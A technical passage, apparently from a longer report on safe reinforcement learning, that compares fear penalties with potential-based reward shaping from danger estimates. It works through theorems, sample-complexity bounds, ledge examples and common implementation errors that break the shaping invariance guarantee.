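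In other environments the loss can come close to the limit in Theorem 1. Suppose an agent chooses at every step, without end, whether its next state is X or Y. Choosing X gives a task reward of 0.99, and choosing Y gives 0.5. The danger estimates are F(X) = 1 and F(Y) = 0, and λ = 0.5. The penalty reduces the reward for X to 0.49, so the optimal policy under the penalised reward always chooses Y. At γ = 0.99, its task return is 50, compared with 99 for the task-optimal policy.

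The task-optimal policy spends all its time in X, so ε = 1 and the limit is λ/(1 − γ) = 50. The actual loss is 49, and raising the reward for X towards 1 brings the loss as close to 50 as desired. The loss can also come close to the limit when the danger is low. With F(X) = 0.01 and a reward of 0.504 for X, the agent still prefers Y and loses 0.4, against a limit of 0.5. So no tighter limit that depends only on λ, ε and γ can hold in every environment.

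With a penalty weight above 1, the agent can lose all its task reward. If X gives a reward of 1 and Y gives 0, a penalty of more than 1 on X makes the agent stay in Y forever and get no reward. The designer may accept that loss if the danger in X is real, but if it is a false alarm, the agent has given up the reward for no benefit.

### Learning the fear model from limited data

Theorem 2 covers the case where the agent has only an estimate F̂, learned from N labelled states, instead of the correct danger classifier F. The agent may also plan with a discount factor γ_plan below the true γ, which shortens the planning horizon and saves computation.

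The loss 𝓛 in this theorem measures how much worse an agent with F̂ and γ_plan does than an agent with F and γ, when both are scored on the original reward minus the penalty from the correct F. It is averaged over the states that the first agent visits and normalised by 1 − γ. This is different from lost task return. An agent with 𝓛 = 0 does as well as the penalised optimum, which may already have given up task return. An agent that overlooks a real danger can have a large 𝓛 and still lose no task return.

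For task return alone, the exposure bound extends to a learned fear model without a second theorem. The bound holds with F̂ in place of F as long as the agent's policy is optimal for F̂ and the true discount factor.

Theorem 2 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

𝓛 = O( λ × (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_plan) × (V + log(1/δ))/N + (γ − γ_plan)/(1 − γ_plan) )

where O(…) hides a constant factor. V is the VC dimension of the family of possible fear models, meaning the largest number of states that the family can label safe or dangerous in every combination. A more flexible family has a larger V and needs more data. The first term covers labelling errors, each of which changes the reward by λ, and the second covers the shorter planning horizon.

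The idea of planning with a smaller discount factor comes from Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They showed that when an agent plans with a model estimated from data, using a shorter horizon than the true one can produce a better policy. *POMRL* (2022) explains that the best horizon grows with the amount of data, because a short horizon mainly helps when the model is poor.

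The bound in Theorem 2 offers no such benefit. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the labelling term would be 0.2 with no shortening.

| γ_plan | Labelling term | Horizon term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Shortening the horizon reduces the labelling term, but the horizon term rises faster. In an appendix, Lipton and colleagues note that γ_plan = γ is best whenever the labelling term starts below 1. If it starts above 1, the bound is smallest at γ_plan = 0, where the agent ignores the future, but the bound still exceeds 1. They advise against using γ_plan = 0 because the labelling term is only an upper limit on the real error.

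The proof also has a gap when γ_plan is below γ. It assumes that a larger discount factor never lowers a policy's return, which is true only when rewards are non-negative. With the penalty included, the reward is negative wherever λF exceeds the task reward. At λ = 40, this would be true in any Adventure Seeker state with a score above 0.025.

### How many samples the theorem requires

The proof bounds the classifier's error rate by 3,200 × (V + log(1/δ))/N. With V = 100 and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing an error rate of 0.01 requires about 33 million labelled states. The proof sums the effect of wrong labels on two policies, so an error rate of 0.01 on both allows a normalised loss of 2λ × 0.01, which is 0.01 at λ = 0.5 and 0.8 at λ = 40.

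The figure of 33 million reflects the method of proof more than the difficulty of the problem. Lipton and colleagues cite two works for it. One of them, Hanneke's *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015), settled how the number of samples must grow as the target error shrinks. Its constant is 1,800, and Hanneke calls his constants "quite large". His result applies to a majority vote among many classifiers, each trained on a different subset of the data. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) proved that a vote among three classifiers is enough, but with a constant of 10 million.

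An older bound, which Hanneke uses as a step in his proof, covers any single classifier that labels all its training data correctly. It has an extra logarithmic factor but a much smaller constant. The table gives the number of samples each result requires for V = 100, δ = 0.05 and an error rate of 0.01.

| Result | Learning method | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Constant in Theorem 2 | Classifier with the fewest training errors | 33 million |
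| Hanneke | Majority vote of many classifiers | 19 million |
| Rawal and Zhivotovskiy | Majority vote of three classifiers | 103 billion |
| Older bound | Any classifier with no training errors | 279,000 |
| Lower bound | Any method | 297 |

The first four rows give sufficient numbers, and the last gives a number below which no method can offer the guarantee in every case. Under the assumptions behind these results, the real requirement therefore lies between 297 and 279,000. A neural network usually has a VC dimension far above 100, which would raise all the sufficient numbers.

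The rate in Theorem 2 is also slightly better than its learning method can achieve. The theorem assumes a single classifier with the fewest training errors. *Majority-of-Three* (2024) explains that such classifiers do not generally reach the optimal rate because their error includes an additional logarithmic factor. This mistake has no practical effect, since with a constant as large as 3,200, the stated limit would fail only at astronomically large sample sizes.

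A bigger problem is that all these results assume independent samples with correct labels, while a fear model learns from consecutive states of the same episodes, and its labels depend partly on luck. In an environment like the ledge, the same state can come shortly before a catastrophe in one episode and lead to safety in the next. With noisy labels, the number of samples needed generally grows with the square of 1/error instead of 1/error. However, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) notes that choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors is optimal in that setting.

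### Where the samples come from

Theorem 2 also depends on which states the classifier is trained on. Its proof bounds the classifier's errors on the states that the agent visits when it follows the optimal policy for F̂. But the agent can't follow that policy until F̂ has been trained, so the training data came from some earlier policy.

In their appendix, Lipton and colleagues consider the case where the fear model trains on states from the previous policy. The bound then gains an extra term, equal to λ/(1 − γ_plan) times the total change in how often the agent visits each state. With γ_plan = γ, the normalised term is λ times that change. If 1% of visits move from some states to others, the total change is 0.02 (0.01 lost and 0.01 gained), and at λ = 0.5 the extra term is 0.01. If the new policy visits entirely different states, the total change is 2 and the extra term is 1. The term disappears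 only when the policy stops changing.

A stable policy still doesn't guarantee a small loss, because the proof also requires F̂ to be accurate on the states that the better policy would visit. In the example with X and Y, F̂ might mistakenly give X a score of 1 even though X is perfectly safe. The agent then stays in Y, where F̂ is correct, and more data from Y can't correct the mistake about X. Its training data contain no errors and its policy no longer changes, so both the labelling term and the extra term can shrink to zero. Yet the agent earns 50 instead of 99, a normalised loss of 0.49.

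Exploration can correct the fear model when it wrongly marks a safe state X as deadly. The intrinsic fear agent sometimes acts at random, so it would occasionally enter X, survive, and add X to its store of safe states. This works when trying X does little harm, but it means testing states that the fear model marks as deadly, and some of them will be deadly.

A designer can also try to detect when the classifier's predictions are unreliable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) warns that a single classifier can be overconfident in states that its training data barely cover. It trains several classifiers from different starting points to capture this uncertainty and uses them to make safety predictions more conservative. This protects against missed dangers, but more conservative scores in unfamiliar states would make a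 false alarm like the one at X harder for an agent with a fear penalty to overcome.

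## Why a danger potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged

A fear penalty can reduce task return because the agent never recovers the reward it loses to the penalty. With a danger potential, the agent does recover that reward, and the invariance theorem of Ng and colleagues follows from adding up the losses and gains over an episode.

### The proof

Suppose the agent makes three moves, from s₀ to s₁, s₂ and s₃. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward on each move, and discounting multiplies these additions by 1, γ and γ². They sum to

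[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels (a telescoping sum). After N moves, shaping has added a total of γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), which depends only on the agent's first state, its last state and the number of moves.

The conditions below make the term for the final state vanish. The return with shaping, J′(π), is then

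J′(π) = J(π) − Φ(s₀)

The agent does not choose its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount. The policy with the highest task return therefore still has the highest shaped return.

The potential terms cancel within each episode, before any averaging over chance events, so the result holds for any transition probabilities and the designer doesn't need to know them. If every episode starts in the same state, shaping also leaves the spread of returns unchanged. A designer who ranks policies by their average return minus some multiple of the standard deviation would then get the same ranking with or without shaping.

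The same sum works from any later state. If the agent takes action a in state s and then follows some policy, its Q-value changes to

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping the reward with a danger potential Φ subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s, so the best action in each state stays the best. Ng and colleagues derive this from the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that follows. They subtract Φ(s) from both sides and rearrange the terms to get the Bellman equation for the shaped problem.

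Shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so it also preserves near-optimal policies. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best shaped return also falls 0.1 short of the best task return. This matters because training a neural network rarely produces an exactly optimal policy.

### The conditions

In a task that never ends, the final-state term γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero as N grows if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. A danger potential is always bounded because it lies between −λ and 0. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the term's magnitude is below 0.00003 after 100 moves.

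In a task that ends, the potential must be zero in the state where the episode stops. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the final state depends on the agent's earlier actions, so a non-zero potential there could favour one ending over another. The rule applies to any state where an episode stops, including one the agent occupies when time runs out. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it without stopping. A catastrophe that ends the episode must therefore have a danger potential of zero, although the natural danger estimate for a catastrophe is 1.

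The shaping term must also use the same discount factor as the return, or the potentials of intermediate states do not cancel. When there is no discounting, Ng and colleagues also assume that every policy eventually reaches an end state.

None of these conditions requires the danger estimate to be accurate. In the earlier example, a false alarm about the safe state X drove the agent away, but a danger potential built from the same mistaken score would leave staying in X optimal. Because errors in a fixed danger potential don't change which policies are optimal, we don't need a theorem to bound their effect on the optimum, as we do for the fear penalty.

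### The refund on the ledge

In the ledge example, let the start S have a danger estimate of 0, so that only the ledge L has a non-zero potential, Φ(L) = −λF(L). Stepping onto the ledge adds γΦ(L) − Φ(S) = −0.9λF(L) to the reward. Leaving it adds 0 − Φ(L) = λF(L), whether the agent reaches the goal or falls. This bonus arrives one move after the penalty, so discounting reduces it to 0.9λF(L), and the two cancel exactly.

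The table shows the rewards and the expected return of the ledge route when F(L) = 1.

| λ | Reward for stepping onto the ledge | Reward for reaching the goal | Reward for falling | Return with danger potential | Return with fear penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8.55 | 8.55 |
| 1 | −0.9 | 11 | 1 | 8.55 | 7.55 |
| 40 | −36 | 50 | 40 | 8.55 | −31.45 |

The detour returns 8.1 in every row under either method, so with a danger potential the ledge stays ahead by 0.45 at any λ.

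The reward of 40 for falling off a ledge cancels the penalties the agent received on the way there, and reaching the goal would have cancelled them too. Reaching the goal is therefore still worth exactly 10 more than falling, even though rewarding a fall looks perverse.

If the start state S also counts as dangerous, the returns of both routes rise by the same amount. With λ = 1 and F(S) = 1, the ledge returns 9.55 and the detour 9.1. The agent gets a bonus for leaving S without having been penalized for entering it, and it gets the same bonus on either route.

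An agent that stays in danger forever also recovers the entry penalty. In the earlier walk into a region where F = 0.5, the agent lost 0.45 on entry and gained 0.05 on every further step inside. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, those gains add up to 0.45 if it never leaves. If it does leave, it receives a single gain on exit, with the same discounted value as the gains it would have received by staying.

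The fear penalty is what remains of potential-based shaping when the refund is missing. To see this, take the slightly larger potential Φ(s) = −λF(s)/γ. The shaping term on a move from s to s′ is then

−λF(s′) + λF(s)/γ

The first part is the fear penalty for entering s′. The rest is a bonus for leaving s, which cancels the earlier penalty for entering it. The bonus comes one step after that penalty, so it is divided by γ to offset the extra discounting. Without the bonus, the penalties add up to λD(π), which differs between policies and so can change their ranking.

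### An unsafe optimum stays unsafe

By the invariance theorem, adding a danger potential doesn't change which policies are optimal, so a risk worth taking under the task reward alone is still worth taking with the potential added. The task-optimal policy on the ledge falls in one episode out of twenty, and it remains optimal however large the danger potential is. An agent trained with the potential may avoid the ledge for a while, but it will return there if training succeeds.

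A designer who wants the detour has to change the task reward itself. Subtracting 12 for a fall, for example, reduces the ledge's return to 8.01, just below the detour's 8.1. Adding a danger potential to this new reward would leave the detour optimal, even if the potential had the wrong sign and was highest at the ledge.

Even the most informative potential has this limit. In *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) prove that if Φ(s) is the highest return the agent can achieve from s, the best action in each state has an expected shaped reward of zero and every other action has a negative one. In the ledge example, these potentials are 8.55 at S, 9.5 at L, 9 at A and 10 at B. Stepping onto the ledge earns 0.9 × 9.5 − 8.55 = 0, and turning towards the detour earns 0.9 × 9 − 8.55 = −0.45.

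The difference between the two routes is still 0.45 in favour of the ledge, but all of it now appears on the first move, so the agent can discover it before reaching the goal. Shaping changes when the agent receives information about the task reward. This fits Wiewiora's proof in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner can get the same updates without shaping by starting with Q-values based on the potential.

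The result also holds for several agents that affect one another. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) prove that potential-based shaping preserves every Nash equilibrium, a set of policies where no agent can do better by changing only its own. Each agent can have a different potential, so two self-driving cars could use different danger estimates without removing an equilibrium in which both drive carefully. If the original rewards also have an equilibrium in which both drive recklessly, shaping preserves that one too.

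### Bonuses that an agent can collect in a loop

The need for a refund is easier to see with a bonus than with a penalty. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a bonus whenever it headed towards the goal and lost nothing when it turned back. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned the bonus again on the half of each circle that led towards the goal.

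A presentation of the theorem by Ng and colleagues reduces the problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Every ordinary move gives a reward of -1, and reaching the goal gives 100, with no discounting. Suppose a designer adds 3 for each ordinary move towards the goal. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives -1, so each round trip adds 1 to the agent's return. The agent can always increase its return by making another round trip before it finishes.

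The potential-based version assigns potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the four positions and 9 to the goal. A step forward still gives a reward of 2, but a step back now gives −4. A round trip therefore totals −2, as it did before shaping. (Subtracting 9 from every potential would make the goal's potential zero, as the theorem requires, without changing any of these rewards.) Grześ describes the general fault in the same terms: an agent that is rewarded for entering an area but not penalized for leaving gains by going back repeatedly.

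When there is no discounting, this suggests testing an added reward by summing it around any loop that returns the agent to where it started. A potential-based term always sums to zero, just as a walker who returns to the same spot has climbed as much as they have descended. The bicycle bonus instead sums to +3 for each step forward and back.

A fear penalty adds up to −λ times the sum of the danger estimates around the loop, which is negative whenever the loop passes through danger. The agent can't gain reward by repeating the loop, as it could with the bicycle bonus, but the penalty can stop it from completing loops that the task requires. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 2 for each circuit of a neighbourhood and must cross one busy road, where F = 0.5. At λ = 5, the penalty is 2.5 per circuit, so the robot does better by staying in its depot. With a danger potential of the same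 weight, it would lose 2.5 when it entered the road and get 2.5 back when it left.

Staying in the depot may be the right policy if the crossing really is that dangerous. The loop test only shows whether the added term can change the task, not whether the change is an improvement.

### The converse

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added term that is not potential-based changes the optimal policy for some environment and task reward. Lu and colleagues give a version of the proof for games, and its central example works for a single agent.

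The agent starts in one state and can reach the end either directly or through a middle state. Let b(s, s′) be the added term on a move from s to s′, and define

Δ = b(start, middle) + γb(middle, end) − b(start, end)

Δ is how much more reward the added term b gives on the indirect route than on the direct one. If Δ were zero for every start and middle state, b would be potential-based, with Φ(s) = −b(s, end). A term that is not potential-based must have a non-zero Δ for some choice of these states. The proof then sets the task reward to Δ/2 for the direct move and to zero for all others.

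| Route | Task return | Return with the added term |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Δ/2 | Δ/2 + b(start, end) |
| Through the middle state | 0 | Δ + b(start, end) |

If Δ is positive, the direct route is better by Δ/2 under the task reward and worse by Δ/2 after the term is added. If Δ is negative, the direct route goes from worse to better.

For a fear penalty, let the middle state have F = 1 and the end have F = 0. Then Δ = −λ, and the task reward for the direct move is −λ/2, which could represent a toll. Without the penalty, the agent avoids the toll by going through the middle state. With the penalty, that route loses λ in reward, so the agent takes the direct move and loses λ/2 instead.

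A potential-based term leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. Given any other term, we can construct an environment where they change, but they may not change in the designer's environment. In the ledge example, a fear penalty with λ = 0.4 doesn't change the optimal policy.

According to the abstract of the original paper, a term that lacks the potential-based form may mislead the agent ["unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP"](). The original proof allows a move between any two states, so the environment it constructs might require a robot to teleport. A designer who knows that the robot can't teleport might hope that this assumption would make a wider range of danger terms safe.

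Knowing in advance that some moves are impossible, such as diagonal moves on a grid, usually doesn't give the designer more freedom in what to add to the reward. Jenner and colleagues prove this for any set of excluded moves, assuming only that wherever two next states are possible, the agent could have different actions that lead to them. Potential-based terms with a bounded potential are still the only additions that preserve the optimal policies for every remaining environment and every task reward.

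Knowing something about the task reward is more useful. For example, a designer who knows that the ledge route scores 0.45 more than the best alternative also knows that a penalty of less than 0.45 on that route can't change which route is optimal.

### A loop test with discounting

With discounting, potential-based terms can fail the simple loop test. An agent that leaves s and returns after n moves collects a total of −(1 − γⁿ)Φ(s) from shaping, which is zero only if Φ(s) is zero. If F = 0.5 at s, λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, a two-move loop gives a total of 0.095. Every other two-move loop from s gives the same total, so the agent cannot exploit it.

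The fair comparison is therefore between two routes with the same start, end and length. The smallest such pair, which Jenner and colleagues call a diamond, is two routes of two moves each that separate and meet again. They define the curl of a reward term on a diamond as the term's discounted total along one route minus its discounted total along the other. The name comes from physics, where the curl of a force field helps show whether the work done in moving an object depends on its path.

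A potential-based term has zero curl on every diamond. For a fear penalty on the routes s → x → z and s → y → z, the charges for entering z cancel, and the curl is

λ[F(y) − F(x)]

This is zero only if x and y are equally dangerous. Suppose the ledge led to B, the last stop on the detour, instead of to the goal. The routes S → L → B and S → A → B would form a diamond, and the fear penalty would have a curl of −λF(L). The danger potential would have a curl of zero, because it would subtract 0.9λF(L) on the way onto the ledge and add back the same amount, after discounting, on the way off.

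A curl of zero doesn't always prove that a term is harmless. In the original ledge example, the two routes have different lengths, so there is no diamond on which the fear penalty's curl could be nonzero. Jenner and colleagues therefore add a condition: any two moves from the same state must be able to lead to a common state one move later. Under that condition, they can fill the space between any two endless routes from the same start with diamonds. The difference between the routes' totals is a discounted sum of the diamonds' curls, so if every curl is zero, all such routes have the same total.

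When the condition fails, the designer can compare longer routes directly. If the designer treats the goal as a state where the agent waits without reward, the ledge route plus one waiting move is as long as the detour. The fear penalty then totals −λF(L) on the ledge route and zero on the detour.

Jenner and colleagues also show how to recover the potential when it exists. The potential of a state s is minus the discounted sum of the added term along any endless route from s, and every route must give the same sum. For example, if the danger score is a constant f and the task never ends, subtracting λf at each step gives a sum of −λf/(1 − γ) on every route. The penalty is therefore potential-based, with Φ(s) = λf/(1 − γ) in every state. If the agent can end the episode, a shorter route has a smaller total penalty, and no potential fits.

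## Where the invariance guarantee fails

A danger potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged only if later shaping rewards fully cancel the penalty for entering danger. Small coding errors or an unsuitable potential can leave part of that penalty in place permanently. The remaining penalty is often much smaller than a fear penalty of the same weight. However, a designer who trusts the theorem has no reason to keep λ small, and a large λ can make even a small remaining penalty affect which policy is optimal.

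### A catastrophe that keeps its potential

A designer who applies Φ(s) = −λF(s) to every state gives the fall a potential of −λ, when the theorem requires zero. The move from the ledge to the fall then adds λF(L) − 0.9λ to the reward instead of λF(L). The agent loses the extra 0.9λ on its second move, with probability 0.05, so the ledge's return drops by

0.9 × 0.05 × 0.9λ = 0.0405λ

Without the penalty, the ledge's return is 0.45 higher than the detour's, so the detour becomes optimal once λ exceeds about 11.1. At λ = 40, the ledge's return is 6.93 instead of 8.55.

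This error has the same effect as correct shaping plus a reward of −0.9λ for falling. A designer who wants a safer optimum might welcome that effect, but putting the penalty in the task reward, where its size doesn't depend on the shaping weight, would be clearer.

The agent would receive the missing reward if the episode continued after the fall. Jenner and colleagues treat a terminal state as one that leads back to itself forever. With a potential of −λ, each step there would add 0.1λ to the reward, for a discounted total of λ, exactly the missing amount. Training code usually stops the episode at the fall, so the agent never receives this reward.

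Grześ gives an example in which the leftover potential reverses a choice between two endings. One ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. From a state with zero potential, the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ. The agent prefers the zero-reward ending whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. With several agents, the leftover potential can also introduce a new Nash equilibrium.

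Leaving out the shaping term on the final move does not restore the guarantee. Grześ had suggested this repair in earlier work, but later pointed out that it only moves the problem back one step, to the potentials of the states before the end. In the ledge example, the repair is worse than the original error, because the agent loses 0.9λF(L) when it steps onto the ledge and recovers none of it when it leaves. With F(L) = 1, the detour becomes optimal at λ = 0.5, nearly as low a value as under a fear penalty.

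Giving every terminal state the same non-zero potential doesn't work either if episodes differ in length, because discounting shrinks the leftover more on a longer route. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, use this to explain why adding a constant c to every reward can change the optimal policy. The constant is the shaping term for a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state, including the terminal ones. This is why the optimal route switches to the detour under the constant that Mhamed and Gu add to keep rewards non-negative. With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the leftover is −8.1 on the ledge route and −7.29 on the detour, and the difference of 0.81 is larger than the ledge's lead.

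### Episodes that run out of time

Many training programs end an episode after a fixed number of moves, T. If the last state keeps its potential, the return includes a leftover term, −γᵀλF(s_T), which penalizes the agent for being in danger when time runs out. This penalty depends only on the last state.

The leftover penalty shrinks quickly as episodes get longer. At γ = 0.99, ending in a state with F = 1 lowers the discounted return by 0.37λ after 100 moves but only 0.007λ after 500.

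The earlier example with X and Y shows how a danger potential with a cutoff differs from a fear penalty. X gives 0.99 per step and has F = 1, while Y gives 0.5 and has F = 0. With λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, a fear penalty keeps the agent in Y on every move. With a danger potential and a cutoff, an agent that can observe the time step stays in X until the last move and then goes to Y. On that move, X would give 0.49 more task reward but add a penalty of 0.495 that no later step cancels.

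Setting the last potential to zero removes the leftover term if the learner treats the cutoff as a real ending. Some learners treat it as an interruption and add an estimate of the reward the agent would have received from s_T onwards. That estimate already includes the reward for leaving s_T, which offsets the penalty for entering it, so the potential at s_T should keep its usual value. Setting it to zero would remove the penalty but keep the offsetting reward, and the agent would gain by being in danger at the cutoff.

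Planning algorithms that search only a few moves ahead have a similar problem. A planner that searches one move ahead from S finds no task reward on either route but a shaped reward of −0.9λF(L) for stepping onto the ledge, so any positive λ makes it choose the detour. Grześ cites a proof by Eck and colleagues that, when the potential at the end of the search isn't zero, planning with shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy only as the search depth approaches infinity.

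### Leaving out the discount factor

The invariance guarantee fails if a designer leaves out the γ and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping term. This version is appealing because it lowers the reward when danger rises, raises it when danger falls, and leaves it unchanged when danger stays the same. The correct term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), seems odd by comparison because it adds (1 − γ)λF to the reward for each step at a constant level of danger. It can even reward a small increase in danger. With γ = 0.9, a move from F = 0.5 to F = 0.55 adds 0.005λ.

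The simpler term contains a hidden fear penalty:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] − (1 − γ)λF(s′)

The part in brackets is correct shaping, which does not change the optimal policy. The rest is a fear penalty with weight (1 − γ)λ. In the ledge example with F(L) = 1, the agent loses λ when it enters the ledge and regains λ one move later, discounted to 0.9λ. This lowers the return from taking the ledge by 0.1λ, and the detour becomes optimal at λ = 4.5.

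The lost task return is at most (1 − γ)λD(π*). Danger exposure D(π*) can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the loss can't exceed λ, however long the task lasts. A full fear penalty can reduce task return by up to λ/(1 − γ), which is 100 times as much at γ = 0.99.

Using the wrong discount factor can also make danger attractive. If the shaping code uses γ_Φ and the learner uses γ, shaping leaves a fear penalty with weight (γ_Φ − γ)λ, which becomes a bonus when γ_Φ is below γ. For example, if a designer raises the learner's discount factor from 0.95 to 0.99 but forgets to change the shaping code, the agent earns a bonus of 0.04λ for every step into a state with F = 1.

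The table compares these errors in the ledge example, with γ = 0.9 and F(L) = 1.

| Term added to the reward | Loss on the ledge route | λ at which the detour becomes optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Fear penalty | λ | 0.45 |
| Shaping, with no term on the final move | 0.9λ | 0.5 |
| Shaping without the discount factor | 0.1λ | 4.5 |
| Shaping, with a potential of −λ for the fall | 0.0405λ | 11.1 |
| Correct shaping | 0 | Never |

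### Danger estimates that change during training

A learned danger estimate keeps changing while the agent trains, but the early invariance proofs assumed that each state's potential stays the same. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the result to potentials that change over time. Their shaping term is

γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

where t is the time at which the agent arrives in s, and t + 1 the time at which it arrives in s′. Each visit to a state uses a single value of its potential, fixed on arrival. That value sets both the charge for entering and the refund for leaving, so the two cancel even if the estimate changes in between.

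Using the newest estimate for the refund breaks this rule. Suppose F(L) is 0.2 when the agent steps onto the ledge, so the penalty is 0.18λ. The fear model then updates, and F(L) rises to 1 before the agent moves again. A refund based on the new value is worth 0.9λ after discounting, so visiting the ledge adds 0.72λ to the agent's return. If the estimate had fallen, the visit would have reduced the return. The intrinsic fear algorithm updates its fear model on every turn, so a shaping version would need to store the estimate used at each arrival. The error disappears once the estimate settles, but until then the agent earns extra reward for visiting states whose estimated danger is rising.

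Wiewiora proved that shaping with a fixed potential is equivalent to starting with different Q-values, but Müller and Kudenko note that this proof no longer applies when the potential changes.

A replay buffer causes a further problem. The learner samples individual moves from many episodes, so the penalty for entering a state and the offsetting reward for leaving it may come from different visits. If the buffer stores shaped rewards, it might contain a step onto the ledge from when F(L) was 0 and a crossing from when F(L) was 1. A learner that combines the two applies no penalty for entering but adds the full reward for leaving, so it overestimates the ledge's return by 0.9λ.

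The designer can avoid this by recomputing the shaping term for every stored move whenever the potential changes. This departs from Devlin and Kudenko's rule, since it replaces the values the agent used at the time. But every shaping term in the buffer then uses the same potential function, so the theorem for fixed potentials applies. The Q-network still reflects the old potential and has to adjust. In each state, the correct Q-values of all actions shift by the same amount, but the network may learn the shift for some actions before others and rank them wrongly in the meantime.

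Müller and Kudenko (2026) recompute the buffer in this way in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. Their potential measures progress towards a goal, not danger, but the mathematics is the same. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, compares pairs of images from a simulated robot's training and picks the one closer to the goal. A second network learns a score from these choices. The potential is this score scaled to between 0 and 0.9, except in terminal states, where it is zero. The program collects 20 new comparisons every 4,000 steps, then retrains the second network and recomputes the stored rewards.

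The small vision-language models chose correctly between 48% and 75% of the time across seven tasks, such as opening a drawer or a microwave. Always choosing the first image would have been correct 49.5% of the time. In a separate test on opening a door, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with one that always gave the wrong answer. The agent still learned the task, though slowly at first.

They also tried adding a learned score directly to the reward, without the potential-based form. In three of the five tasks where they compared the two methods in detail, this interfered with learning a good policy. This fits the theory, although a changed optimum and slow learning can't be fully told apart in a training run of limited length. Müller and Kudenko also warn that frequent changes in the shaped rewards may make it harder for training to converge.

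### Danger estimates that depend on the action

Some danger estimates, such as the safety critic of Srinivasan and colleagues, rate actions as well as states. A designer could use one to build a potential Φ(s, a) = −λF(s, a), with the shaping term

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the agent's next action. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, trace this form to Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan. The potentials still cancel along a route, but the Q-values become

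Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a) = Q(s, a) + λF(s, a)

With a potential that depends only on the state, every action in a state gets the same bonus. Here the potential also depends on the action, and a more dangerous action gets a larger bonus. This is because the penalty for an action is subtracted from the reward for the previous move, then added back when the agent takes the action. By the time the agent compares its options, the subtraction has already happened, so only the amount added back affects its choice.

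An agent that acts on these values can therefore choose a dangerous action that it would avoid under the task reward alone. At γ = 0.99, the ledge returns about 9.41 and the detour 9.80, so the detour is optimal for the task. Suppose stepping onto the ledge has F = 1 and every other action has F = 0. Shaping raises the ledge's Q-value to 9.41 + λ and leaves the detour's at 9.80. The agent then takes the ledge for any λ above about 0.4.

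The agent can recover the task-optimal action by adding the potential back when it chooses, picking the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a). This works because the sum equals the original Q-value. The potential added back must be the same one that shaped the Q-values, which is difficult to ensure if the potential is still changing.

### Converting a fear penalty into a potential

Many designers would find it easier to write a penalty or bonus than a potential. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to convert any added reward into a changing, action-dependent potential, and claimed that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If this worked, a designer could keep any fear penalty from reducing task return.

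The method trains a second value function, Φ(s, a), alongside the agent's Q-values. Its reward is the negative of the added reward, so for a fear penalty it learns from +λF(s′). Once learning settles, Φ(s, a) equals λ times the danger exposure that the agent can expect after taking action a. On average, this gives

Φ(s, a) = λF(s′) + γΦ(s′, a′)

which rearranges to

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = −λF(s′)

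The left-hand side is the shaping term and the right-hand side is the fear penalty. The conversion reproduces the original penalty on average, so an agent that maximises the new reward has the same incentive to avoid danger as before.

Harutyunyan and colleagues recognised that an action-dependent potential needs a correction when the agent acts, but argued that the correction should use the initial potential, Φ₀, so that setting Φ₀ to zero would make it unnecessary. Behboudian and colleagues found that using Φ₀ is valid only for the first state and action the agent encounters, because the Q-values at time t differ from the original ones by the current potential, Φₜ. In the ledge example with F(L) = 1, the uncorrected agent compares 8.55 − λ with 8.1 and switches to the detour at λ = 0.45, the same value as with an ordinary fear penalty.

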